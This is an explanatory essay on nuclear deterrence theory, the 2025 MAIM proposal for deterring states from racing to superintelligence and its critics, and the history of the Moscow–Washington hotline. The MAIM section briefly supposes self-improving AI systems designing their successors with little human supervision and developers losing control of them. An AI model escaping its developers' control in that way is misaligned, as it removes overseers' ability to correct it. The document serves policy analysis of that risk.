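When either country's weapons can survive a first strike, the other has less reason to launch one. Each government therefore has an interest in the safety of the weapons aimed at its own country. Schelling accepted this odd conclusion, and thought that if missile submarines really were impossible to find, Americans should perhaps not even wish to be the only ones who had them.

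Exposed weapons have the opposite effect. Ellsberg's example was the plan to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them at the start, so they would add little to its losses if it struck first. But they would add to its losses if the United States struck first. In the illustration, if Soviet losses from being struck first rise from 100 to 150 while losses from striking first stay at 60, the Soviet threshold falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Wohlstetter had made the same point without the formula. In the version of the essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), he warned that missiles near the Soviet Union which couldn't survive an attack would tend to provoke a war.

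A crisis can lower the threshold without any change in the weapons. If a state expects to lose 30 from a serious political defeat if peace holds, and 60 if it strikes first, striking first becomes attractive once it puts the chance of being attacked above about 43 per cent.

### Schelling's two models

Schelling's results were less dramatic than the story of fear feeding on fear. In his first model, both governments are rational, but each has a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. He scored peace as 1, a successful surprise attack as 0.5, suffering one as −0.5 and a simultaneous attack as 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of an irrational attack, a government can expect an average score of 0.64 from waiting and only 0.4 from attacking. Both therefore wait, and each can work out that the other will. If the chance is 80 per cent on each side, both attack.

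In this model, either one side already has enough reason to attack, or both hold back despite the extra worry about what the other is thinking. The fears do not build up gradually, and governments that understand each other's position well enough can reason their way out of the spiral.

Schelling got a real spiral only after he changed his assumption about fear. He supposed that a nervous homeowner becomes more likely to shoot by accident, instead of calmly choosing whether to shoot. Governments face a similar risk from their warning systems. Operators can set a system to miss fewer attacks, but it will then mistake more birds for bombers. A government that grows more afraid accepts more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has a good reason to accept more false alarms too. Depending on how strongly each reacts to the other, the danger may level off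 or keep growing.

Both governments would often be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. But neither could easily check how the other's officers would interpret a blip on a screen. Schelling suggested that it might be easier to improve the equipment on both sides, and that the richer country might even pay for its rival's.

This fits awkwardly with the advice in R-266. Wohlstetter and colleagues wanted unidentified aircraft to trigger an automatic evacuation of the bombers, with the trigger sensitive enough to go off two or three times a year as practice. But bombers can take off and come back. By 1958 the Air Force was sending them up with orders to return unless they received a further instruction to attack. A missile could not be recalled, so a force that had to launch its missiles on warning was much more dangerous than one that could send up its bombers.

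Schelling also showed that smaller arsenals are not always more stable. If each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate effectively, an attacker facing 200 missiles needs slightly more than 200 of its own to prevent that. It needs more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Hiding a few extra missiles in breach of an agreement also matters less when forces are larger. This was one reason Schelling wanted arms control to aim at stability rather than simply at fewer weapons.

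The calculation was deliberately simple, with one warhead on each missile. If a missile carries several accurate warheads, it can destroy several missiles, and the advantage can return to the attacker.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Survivable forces can deter an all-out attack. But a government's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited attack on an ally is hard to believe, because it would lose its own cities. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead.

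He imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and says that both will die unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This can work even if the driver doesn't intend to crash, because the hitchhiker knows that a crash might happen anyway at high speed. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no useful threat.

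Limited war between nuclear powers could work the same way. Western troops in Europe might not be able to stop a Soviet invasion, but fighting them would start a conflict that neither side fully controlled. An officer could panic, or a government could misread a movement of aircraft. Schelling compared the troops to a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war. Soviet leaders could believe in this danger even if they doubted that an American president would calmly order an attack.

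A government that threatens certain war must either fight or back down if the opponent goes ahead. If it instead threatens a one-in-twenty risk of war, it will probably avoid war even if it has misjudged the opponent. But avoiding war once is very little evidence that the threat is safe, and taking the same risk five times brings about a 23 per cent chance of war.

A threat that leaves something to chance is in tension with the rest of the theory. It works partly because accidents remain possible, while survivable forces and careful procedures make accidental war less likely. Making all-out nuclear war less likely might even encourage smaller acts of aggression. Schelling didn't resolve this conflict, and it is probably unavoidable if a country wants nuclear weapons to deter anything less than a direct attack on itself.

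### Deterring and compelling

The driver in Schelling's example is trying to make the hitchhiker do something. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called this compellence, as opposed to deterrence. The United States practised deterrence when it warned the Soviet Union not to seize West Berlin, and compellence when it demanded in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove missiles from Cuba.

A government that wants to deter can state its threat, prepare to carry it out and wait. The opponent can comply by doing nothing and say it never intended to attack. A government that wants to compel an opponent to act usually has to start applying pressure and keep it up until the opponent gives in. It needs a deadline, or the opponent can keep promising to act tomorrow. It must also convince the opponent that giving in will end the pressure and won't lead to more demands.

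Giving in to compellence is also more humiliating than being deterred, because everyone can see it happen. For these reasons, compellence is generally harder than deterrence. A threat that could stop a rival from starting a project may fail to make it abandon one in which it has already invested money and prestige.

### The missile gap

The Soviet threat was much smaller than the RAND researchers had feared. After Sputnik, many American officials and journalists believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to help cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

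RAND had helped make the danger seem urgent. In 1956 it warned that Soviet bombers, missiles or both could destroy the planned American force by 1960 or 1961. Its researchers believed they were being cautious, because they generally assumed smaller Soviet forces than the intelligence estimates allowed, and earlier estimates had been too low. In 1958 Wohlstetter warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s.

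In the RAND researchers' defence, their argument for protecting weapons never depended on the Soviet Union having more weapons than the United States. Wohlstetter explicitly criticised the habit of answering each Soviet weapon with a similar American one. Bases and submarines also take years to build, so it made sense to prepare before the threat arrived. These points support the recommendations but not the timing, because the danger depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and ten bombers have much better odds against 25 missiles than against 10,000.

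The error also hid a danger on the Soviet side. In 1962 the Soviet Union had the smaller and more vulnerable force, so by the theory's logic its leaders had more reason than American leaders to fear a first strike and to act hastily in a crisis.

Yet even this small force seems to have deterred the United States, since Kennedy did not think the American lead was decisive. This supports Rovere more than Wohlstetter. A political leader may treat a modest chance of losing a few cities as unacceptable, even if an analyst thinks the country could recover. Wohlstetter was right that a retaliatory force can be too weak to deter, but he probably overestimated how strong it has to be.

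### Rational leaders

Another objection is that the theory requires leaders to be calm and calculating when they are likely to be exhausted and frightened. Schelling admitted at the start of *The Strategy of Conflict* that assuming rational behaviour might produce a caricature. He defended the assumption as a useful way to build a theory, but said one would then have to judge the results against real behaviour.

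The RAND researchers allowed for some irrationality. Schelling's first model includes a chance of mad or mistaken attacks, and his second doesn't require anyone to decide calmly to go to war. Ellsberg listed impulsive behaviour and unauthorised actions by subordinates among the ways deterrence could fail. He argued that the expected result of waiting should be much better than that of striking, so that a small shift in a leader's calculations wouldn't lead him to attack. A force that can survive a first strike also helps a frightened leader, because it gives him more time to decide what to do.

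Deterrence works less well against leaders who are ready to gamble. RAND's 1956 report notes that American officers in November 1941 thought an attack would be too risky for Japan. Japanese planners were then debating whether the chances of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most leaned towards the worse odds, and Japan attacked anyway. Wohlstetter and his colleagues took this as a reason to make retaliation as certain as possible, but it is equally a reason to doubt that any threat works against a government that thinks it will lose by waiting.

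### Where the idea of stability came from

Schelling borrowed the idea of stability from economics, though strategists and historians have often treated it as following from the logic of rational deterrence. He had trained in the 1940s as a Keynesian modeller, studying how a change in spending affects national income, which affects spending in turn. In such a model, an economy is stable if it settles down after a disturbance. A "multiplier" measures how much the first change grows along the way.

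The second half of the 1958 paper has the same structure, with each side's fear in place of spending, and Schelling uses the word "multiplier". He gets this multiplier by assuming that each government reacts to its rival's current behaviour without predicting the rival's response. When both governments in his first model reason fully about each other, the gradual build-up disappears.

A model's origin does not make it wrong. People in a crisis may well react to what they see without thinking several moves ahead, and the case for protecting bombers came from RAND's studies of bases, before Schelling wrote his paper. But the model's origin does mean that nuclear weapons don't guarantee stability between two rational governments. Stability depends on how the governments react to each other, which has to be checked against evidence.

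The word "stability" was also convenient for Schelling's RAND colleagues. His model implied that both sides might be safer with no warning systems at all, but his colleagues wanted more radar. They adopted the language of stability and kept their existing plans. Like deterrence, stability could justify almost any new weapon that was hard to destroy.

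## Can states deter one another from racing to superintelligence?

The RAND researchers wanted each country's weapons to be hard to destroy, but a form of deterrence proposed for AI in March 2025 works only while each country's AI projects are easy to destroy. *Superintelligence Strategy* called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through superintelligence before it succeeded. Every government would expect this, so none would make the bid.

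### Why a rival's project looks like a threat

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a single state with superintelligence could use AI scientists and engineers better than any human to invent new weapons faster than other countries could respond. These AIs might even find a way to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces. The speed at which new weapons would keep arriving is a greater danger than any particular weapon.

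A state in this position could promise to use its power peacefully, but its rivals could not hold it to the promise. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American assurances would comfort Russia, for example.

If the project goes wrong, the rivals are in danger too. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. This could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Developers are also most likely to lose control at this stage, because people would supervise very little of the work. A neighbouring state could therefore fear the project without knowing whether it will succeed, and even an ally might want to stop it.

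Finally, states can act on that fear. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that security at most AI companies was remarkably lax and that the supply chain for the best chips was fragile. Fixing all this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

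Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the argument's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that states will threaten or carry out sabotage whether or not anybody recommends it. The recommendation is that governments make this situation as stable as they can, because it is the safest realistic way to develop superintelligence. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the result would be a disaster.

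### From spying to strikes on data centres

A state would start by spying on its rival's projects. If it saw something alarming, it could move on to covert sabotage of model training, then to open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. After each step, the rival would know it was closer to provoking a more serious response, and both governments would have a chance to negotiate.

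Hendrycks and Khoja list several measures to keep this orderly:

- Governments explain in advance which activities would provoke which response, and keep talking about it as the technology changes.
- They avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.
- They eventually add agreed transparency and inspections to spying and sabotage as a basis for deterrence.

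The original paper also suggested building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents offer limited encouragement, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and North Korea built its bombs anyway. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but an attack on data centres on the American or Chinese mainland would be an attack on a nuclear power.

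The lower steps may also disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, the whole arrangement would depend on the threat of missile strikes. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked, but the resemblance is weaker than the name suggests.

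| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence, especially fully automated AI research |
| Kind of threat | Punishment after the act | Sabotage before the act succeeds |
| Seeing the act in time | The victim only has to know that an attack has happened | Rivals have to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds |
| Recovering or hiding | Protected forces make the balance more stable | A protected or hidden project defeats the threat |

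Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent a missile launch, a single act clearly distinct from ordinary behaviour, whereas companies move towards superintelligence gradually and for commercial reasons. Because they have already started, a rival trying to make them stop is practising what Schelling called compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence.

The most important difference between the RAND theory and MAIM is over protection. In the RAND theory, a country that could survive an attack had less reason to panic, and its rival had less reason to strike. MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

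Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences but think they don't weaken the case for MAIM, because that case rests on the features of AI and the parallel with MAD is a teaching aid. They compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, not to nuclear retaliation. They also set a lower standard of success for MAIM than for MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM would only have to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until governments could agree on something better.

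That is a fair answer to anyone who rejects MAIM only because it differs from MAD. But it also means that the long nuclear peace isn't evidence that MAIM would work.

### Would China act, and would the United States back down?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his odds for each. He assumes the United States is ahead and China is considering sabotage, though the roles could be reversed. Russia might have even more reason to act, because it can't hope to compete in AI.

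| Claim | Odds | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small American lead into an unbeatable one | China would still have nuclear weapons |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust the United States to leave its government in place | China may fear war, or expect to catch up by copying |
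| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | The United States may think China is bluffing, or move its work to protected sites |

Multiplied together, these odds give about 25 per cent. They are one person's judgement, and raising or lowering each by ten points would change the result to 39 or 15 per cent. Still, the calculation shows how an argument's conclusion can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

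The political scientist James Fearon raises a serious objection to the claim about lost power in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Fearon thinks that even a country with far better AI could not count on destroying a well-designed nuclear force or blocking every missile. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off any network. If Fearon is right, falling behind would be damaging but survivable, and China would have much less reason to risk a war.

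Leaders might still act on a mistaken fear. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI will do than on what it can do. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear forces are about to become useless has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

In an earlier critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that anyone could build a decisive lead. China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough once AI systems do the research themselves, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that this won't happen. They also reject the idea that officials would be too short-sighted to respond, because intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when much less is at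 stake.

This makes espionage and preparation very likely, but it is less clear whether a president or party leader would order an attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during its atomic monopoly, perhaps partly because Truman believed he had many years to spare. The case therefore doesn't show what a government would do if it expected to lose its lead within weeks, but it does show that a strong motive and a temporary advantage aren't enough to lead to an attack.

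Chinese leaders may not see the race in these terms. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that artificial general intelligence is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies get there first, steal what it can and then put the technology to better use. Under that strategy, sabotaging American projects would damage the research China hoped to copy.

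### Red lines and escalation

A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which took particular issue with MAIM. Their main objections, which Mazarr repeats in a later essay, were that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They warned that the two governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and could end up with "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

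Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a red line: a large number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that use inexact words like "reasonable". If talks fail to make the limits clear, a first, mild act of sabotage can do so.

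Vague threats can deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft, which keep some distance from NATO territory although nobody has said exactly when NATO would shoot. But both sides can recognise a blackout or an aircraft in the wrong place. AI developers could automate their research one task at a time, and the rival would have to decide which small step was worth fighting over.

To use sabotage as a clear warning, the attacker also has to reveal itself, which gives the victim someone to retaliate against. Otherwise, the victim may blame a failed training run on a software fault or the wrong country and miss the warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never find out who was responsible. That is true of the general risk, but not of a particular attack meant as a warning.

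On the broader risk of escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments would fear each other's projects and consider attacking them even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The RAND critics called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect opinion to come round to this view, pointing out that people in 1930 would have found MAD absurd.

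Some of the danger would exist without a public doctrine, but having one changes what officials prepare for and what they consider normal. A government whose data centres are under attack is also likely to think it is acting in self-defence, so it may matter little which side actually is.

### Could a rival see a breakthrough coming?

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises the objection about visibility and describes two kinds of mistake a state might make. It might see a rival stockpiling chips and attack what turns out to be an ordinary cloud computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough and find out too late.

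Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they don't reveal progress in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior American officials said they were surprised. States could also miss a breakthrough because it happened quickly, or because it could come from any of a dozen or more laboratories. And spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so it may increase tension.

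The unreleased models that Mills's sources described make the problem worse. A foreign government that judged American progress by released products would be badly out of date, and one that heard rumours about the internal models might easily overestimate them.

During the nuclear race, Americans underestimated Soviet progress at one point and overestimated it at another. The first Soviet bomb came earlier than Truman expected, and the missile gap turned out to be imaginary. If American policy had been to destroy Soviet missile factories before the Soviet Union pulled ahead, the belief in a missile gap could have started a war.

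Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take only days or weeks. In that case, Hendrycks and Khoja would use better transparency to set an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. It is unclear whether governments could verify such a line, and it is hard to see how they would get that transparency while each was also preparing to sabotage what it found.

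### A worked example: is the rival weeks away?

If a government hears that a rival may be weeks from a decisive advance, it can sabotage the project now, or spend two weeks checking and attack only if the warning proves true. Officials would have to choose on doubtful evidence. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about an American and a Chinese "moonshot" programme, participants had to judge whether technical claims were true, including some from a company asking for government support.

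The following numbers are invented. If the rival succeeds, the government loses 100 units. Sabotage always works, but the government loses 30 units through retaliation and the risk of war, even if the project was harmless. The check is always accurate, but the rival may finish the project before the check is complete.

Attacking now costs 30. Waiting costs nothing if the warning is false. If it is true, the government loses 100 if the rival finishes during the check and 30 if there is still time to attack. With an even chance of each, a true warning costs a government that waits 65 on average. It should therefore attack at once only if it thinks the warning is more than 46 per cent likely to be true:

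threshold = cost of sabotage ÷ average cost of waiting if the warning is true = 30 ÷ 65

The table shows how this threshold changes with the time available and the kind of attack.

| Chance that the rival finishes during the check | Covert sabotage (cost 10) | Open cyberattack (cost 30) | Missile strike (cost 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 81% | 94% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% | 75% |
| 90% | 11% | 32% | 63% |

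The government should check before attacking if it has plenty of time, unless it is nearly certain or can attack with little downside. When time is short, it should attack on evidence it would normally consider weak.

An example shows how weak the evidence for an attack can be. Suppose 10 of 100 suspicious projects are dangerous. Intelligence analysts raise the alarm over 9 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, over 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so only a third of the alarms are correct. If an open cyberattack is the only option and the rival has an even chance of finishing while the government checks the alarm, the government should wait. If that chance is 90 per cent, a one-in-three alarm is just enough to justify attacking. Two attacks in three will then hit a harmless project, but attacking is still the government's best choice because it would lose so much by waiting.

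The rival can follow the same reasoning, and if it expects an attack, it has a reason to hide its work or speed it up. That leaves less time for checking and lowers the threshold further. The AI Frontiers essay describes how each side could then attack because it expects the other to, like the nervous homeowner and burglar in Schelling's example.

Protection has the opposite effect. Suppose sabotage works only half the time, and a government whose attempt fails suffers the losses from both the attack and the rival's success. In the case with an even chance, the threshold rises from 46 to 75 per cent. Protection makes a project a less tempting target for a government that isn't sure, but it also means rivals can no longer reliably stop the project. It therefore discourages hasty attacks but may encourage racing, and any version of MAIM has to accept some of one danger to reduce the other.

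### Is holding back a stable choice?

Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. The RAND critics pointed out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up to avoid sabotage or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Nuclear deterrence is different, because a country can save its cities from retaliation by not attacking.

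In game theory terms, the question is whether mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It is not one if the prize for winning the race is large enough. Suppose that developing AI slowly alongside a rival is worth 50 to a government, winning the race is worth 100, and a race that ends in sabotage is worth minus 20. The government does better by racing if the chance of successful sabotage is below about 42 per cent. If winning is worth 1,000, it does better by racing unless that chance is above about 93 per cent. If the prize is unlimited, no threat of sabotage can deter it.

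This objection relies heavily on the prize being unlimited, but no government has to think of superintelligence that way. A government that fears losing control of it will value the prize less. Suppose winning is worth 100 if the government keeps control and -100 if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, winning is worth nothing on average, and the government would hold back even without a threat. This fear is probably the best hope for stability, and it depends on leaders believing that their own projects could go wrong.

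Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND version of the objection that MAIM is useful even against a state that races regardless. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. Threats aimed specifically at automated research might push it towards safer methods. And if it rejected all demands for transparency and ignored smaller acts of sabotage, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify these steps, but the main options left would be to accept defeat or attack in earnest. They doubt that any state would defy its rivals to that extent if it expected such a strong response.

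### Protection instead of sabotage

Two RAND proposals from 2026 draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Both countries would also invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare their societies for AI-assisted terrorism and accidents.

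Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Gradual progress would make protection more attractive and sabotage less urgent. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that AI could suddenly begin improving itself very quickly, Mazarr's plan could leave a country well defended only against weapons that are already out of date. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a secret, heavily protected race would make panic more likely.

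Protection is also expensive. Mueller points out that a government pays for most of it in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed, from power lines to people. Better protection for a data centre would not stop its owner from losing control of the system inside. MAIM at least gives other countries a way to intervene against that danger, which a promise never to interfere would remove.

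By early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that leaders in either capital were thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports on China described a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. But intervention is part of Washington's policy debate. In August 2026 CNAS recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. It also recommended raising the subject in talks with Beijing.

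## How did the Moscow–Washington hotline come about, and what did it do in crises?

In the RAND theory, a false alarm can start a war because each side sees the other preparing to fight and has no quick way to ask why. A direct line between the two leaders was an obvious remedy. Schelling was among the first to suggest one, but the two governments did not build it until the Cuban missile crisis prompted them to.

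### The proposal before Cuba

Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, proposed a hotline to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Schelling credited the novel *Red Alert*, later the basis of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, with making both governments more aware of the benefits of direct communication (27east, *High-Stakes Hotline*). Gorkin campaigned in public, asking in 1960, "Must a world be lost for the want of a telephone call?" (quoted in the magazine *Coffee or Die*). That year he also raised the idea with Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and both were interested.

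Their officials were less keen. A presidential task force recommended a link in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. They had an institutional reason to object, since a president with a private line could settle a matter before diplomats or generals had seen the messages. Miller notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the hotline is designed to bypass the normal policy process. Officials may also have worried that a hotline could weaken their deterrent threats. Taylor and Bean (2022) suggest in *Close Calls* that both governments had this fear, presumably because an opponent who can always call for a truce may be willing to push harder.

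In 1962 the American and Soviet governments both included better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties. But the Soviet government would not agree to a communications link separately from the rest of its disarmament programme, and the two sides were nowhere near agreeing on the programme.

### The Cuban missile crisis, message by message

In mid-October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy considered bombing them and invading the island, but chose to start with a naval blockade. After that, the two governments sent their main messages by whatever route they could find.

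| Date | Message | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Kennedy announces the blockade and demands that the missiles go | Television, with an advance copy for the Soviet ambassador |
| 24 October | Khrushchev calls the blockade aggression and refuses to obey it | Diplomatic letter |
| 26 October | Khrushchev suggests that Soviet forces could leave if the United States promises not to invade Cuba | Long private letter through the American embassy in Moscow |
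| 27 October, morning | Khrushchev demands that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey | Radio Moscow |
| 27 October, evening | Kennedy accepts the outline of the first offer and does not mention Turkey | Letter, which the White House also gives to the press |
| 27 October, evening | Kennedy privately promises that the missiles in Turkey will go within months | His brother Robert, in person, to the Soviet ambassador |
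| 28 October | Khrushchev agrees to remove the missiles from Cuba | Radio Moscow |

Officials had to encode, transmit, decode, translate and deliver each diplomatic message, as ScienceNordic's *Red, white, and hot telephones* (2018) explains. This could take up to 12 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded telegrams by Western Union, and its staff could only hope that the messenger who collected them wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way.

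The two letters from Khrushchev caused the most confusion. Kennedy's advisers were still working on a reply to the first when they heard the second on the radio, with a harder demand and a colder tone. Some wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge. That same day, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed its pilot. Khrushchev had not ordered this, but Kennedy had no quick way to find out.

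Improvised channels also caused errors. On 26 October a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, Alexander Feklisov, had lunch with the television reporter John Scali and discussed a deal much like the one in Khrushchev's first letter. The White House took this as an official approach, but Soviet records later indicated that Feklisov had no instructions to make one.

Slow messages were dangerous, especially as officers on both sides were having near-accidents that neither leader knew about. But the delay and confusion also let Kennedy publicly answer the offer he preferred and deal with Turkey privately. On a faster line, he would probably have asked Khrushchev which letter counted, and Khrushchev might have had to insist on the second.

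### Agreement in eight months

On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on reducing the risk of war caused by "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". The United States proposed several measures, including a direct link, and said that governments could adopt them separately. This removed the obstacle that had held up the link earlier in the year. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed the memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament".

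The hotline was easier to agree on than anything since the Baruch Plan, because neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963, Federation of American Scientists' copy) sets up a link "for use in time of emergency". Each government has to keep its own end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum doesn't define an emergency, and as Taylor and Bean point out, it doesn't require either government to use the line.

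### Why a teleprinter

The first hotline linked teleprinters, machines that print typed messages sent from far away, and the American end was in the Pentagon. The red telephone of films and campaign advertisements never existed. American officials had first considered a telephone, but a leader on the phone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or suffer from a poor interpreter. Text gave both leaders time to read a message carefully and think about the answer.

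Each side wrote in its own language. The United States supplied machines for the Kremlin that printed English, and the Soviet Union supplied machines for the Pentagon that printed Russian. The receiving government translated the messages, so its experts could check the sender's exact words.

Operators encrypted the messages on machines from a Norwegian company, combining them with random characters on punched paper tape and using each stretch of tape only once. Each country prepared the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered them through its embassy, so the two could share a code without disclosing how they protected their other secrets. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History Calendar* (2024), a stamp on the side of each roll revealed tampering, because nobody could rewind the paper with exactly the same tension.

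The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup in case the cable was damaged, as it was in 1965 when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. Satellite links came into service in 1978, fax in 1986 and email in 2008. Operators tested the original line every day. The first American test message was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", which used every letter and number on the machine. The first Soviet test message was a poetic description of sunset over Moscow.

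### Nineteen messages in the Six-Day War

The first substantive message came almost four years later, on 5 June 1967, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Israel had just gone to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, while the United States supported Israel, so either superpower could have been drawn in. The crisis had been building for more than three weeks, but neither leader had used the hotline to try to stop it.

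Once the fighting began, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. Operators also used the line to resend one telegram between the two countries' foreign ministers. During the first exchange, American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin", so Johnson's reply began that way. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later recalled in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Soviets had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

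On 6 June messages travelled faster over the hotline than through diplomatic channels. Johnson used it to propose a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal behind the armistice lines. By the time Kosygin answered, more than eight hours later, the Soviet ambassador to the UN had accepted a ceasefire without withdrawal. Thompson thought the United States would probably have agreed to the version with withdrawal, which was better for the Soviet Union's allies. Simon and Simon blame slow communication between Moscow and its mission in New York.

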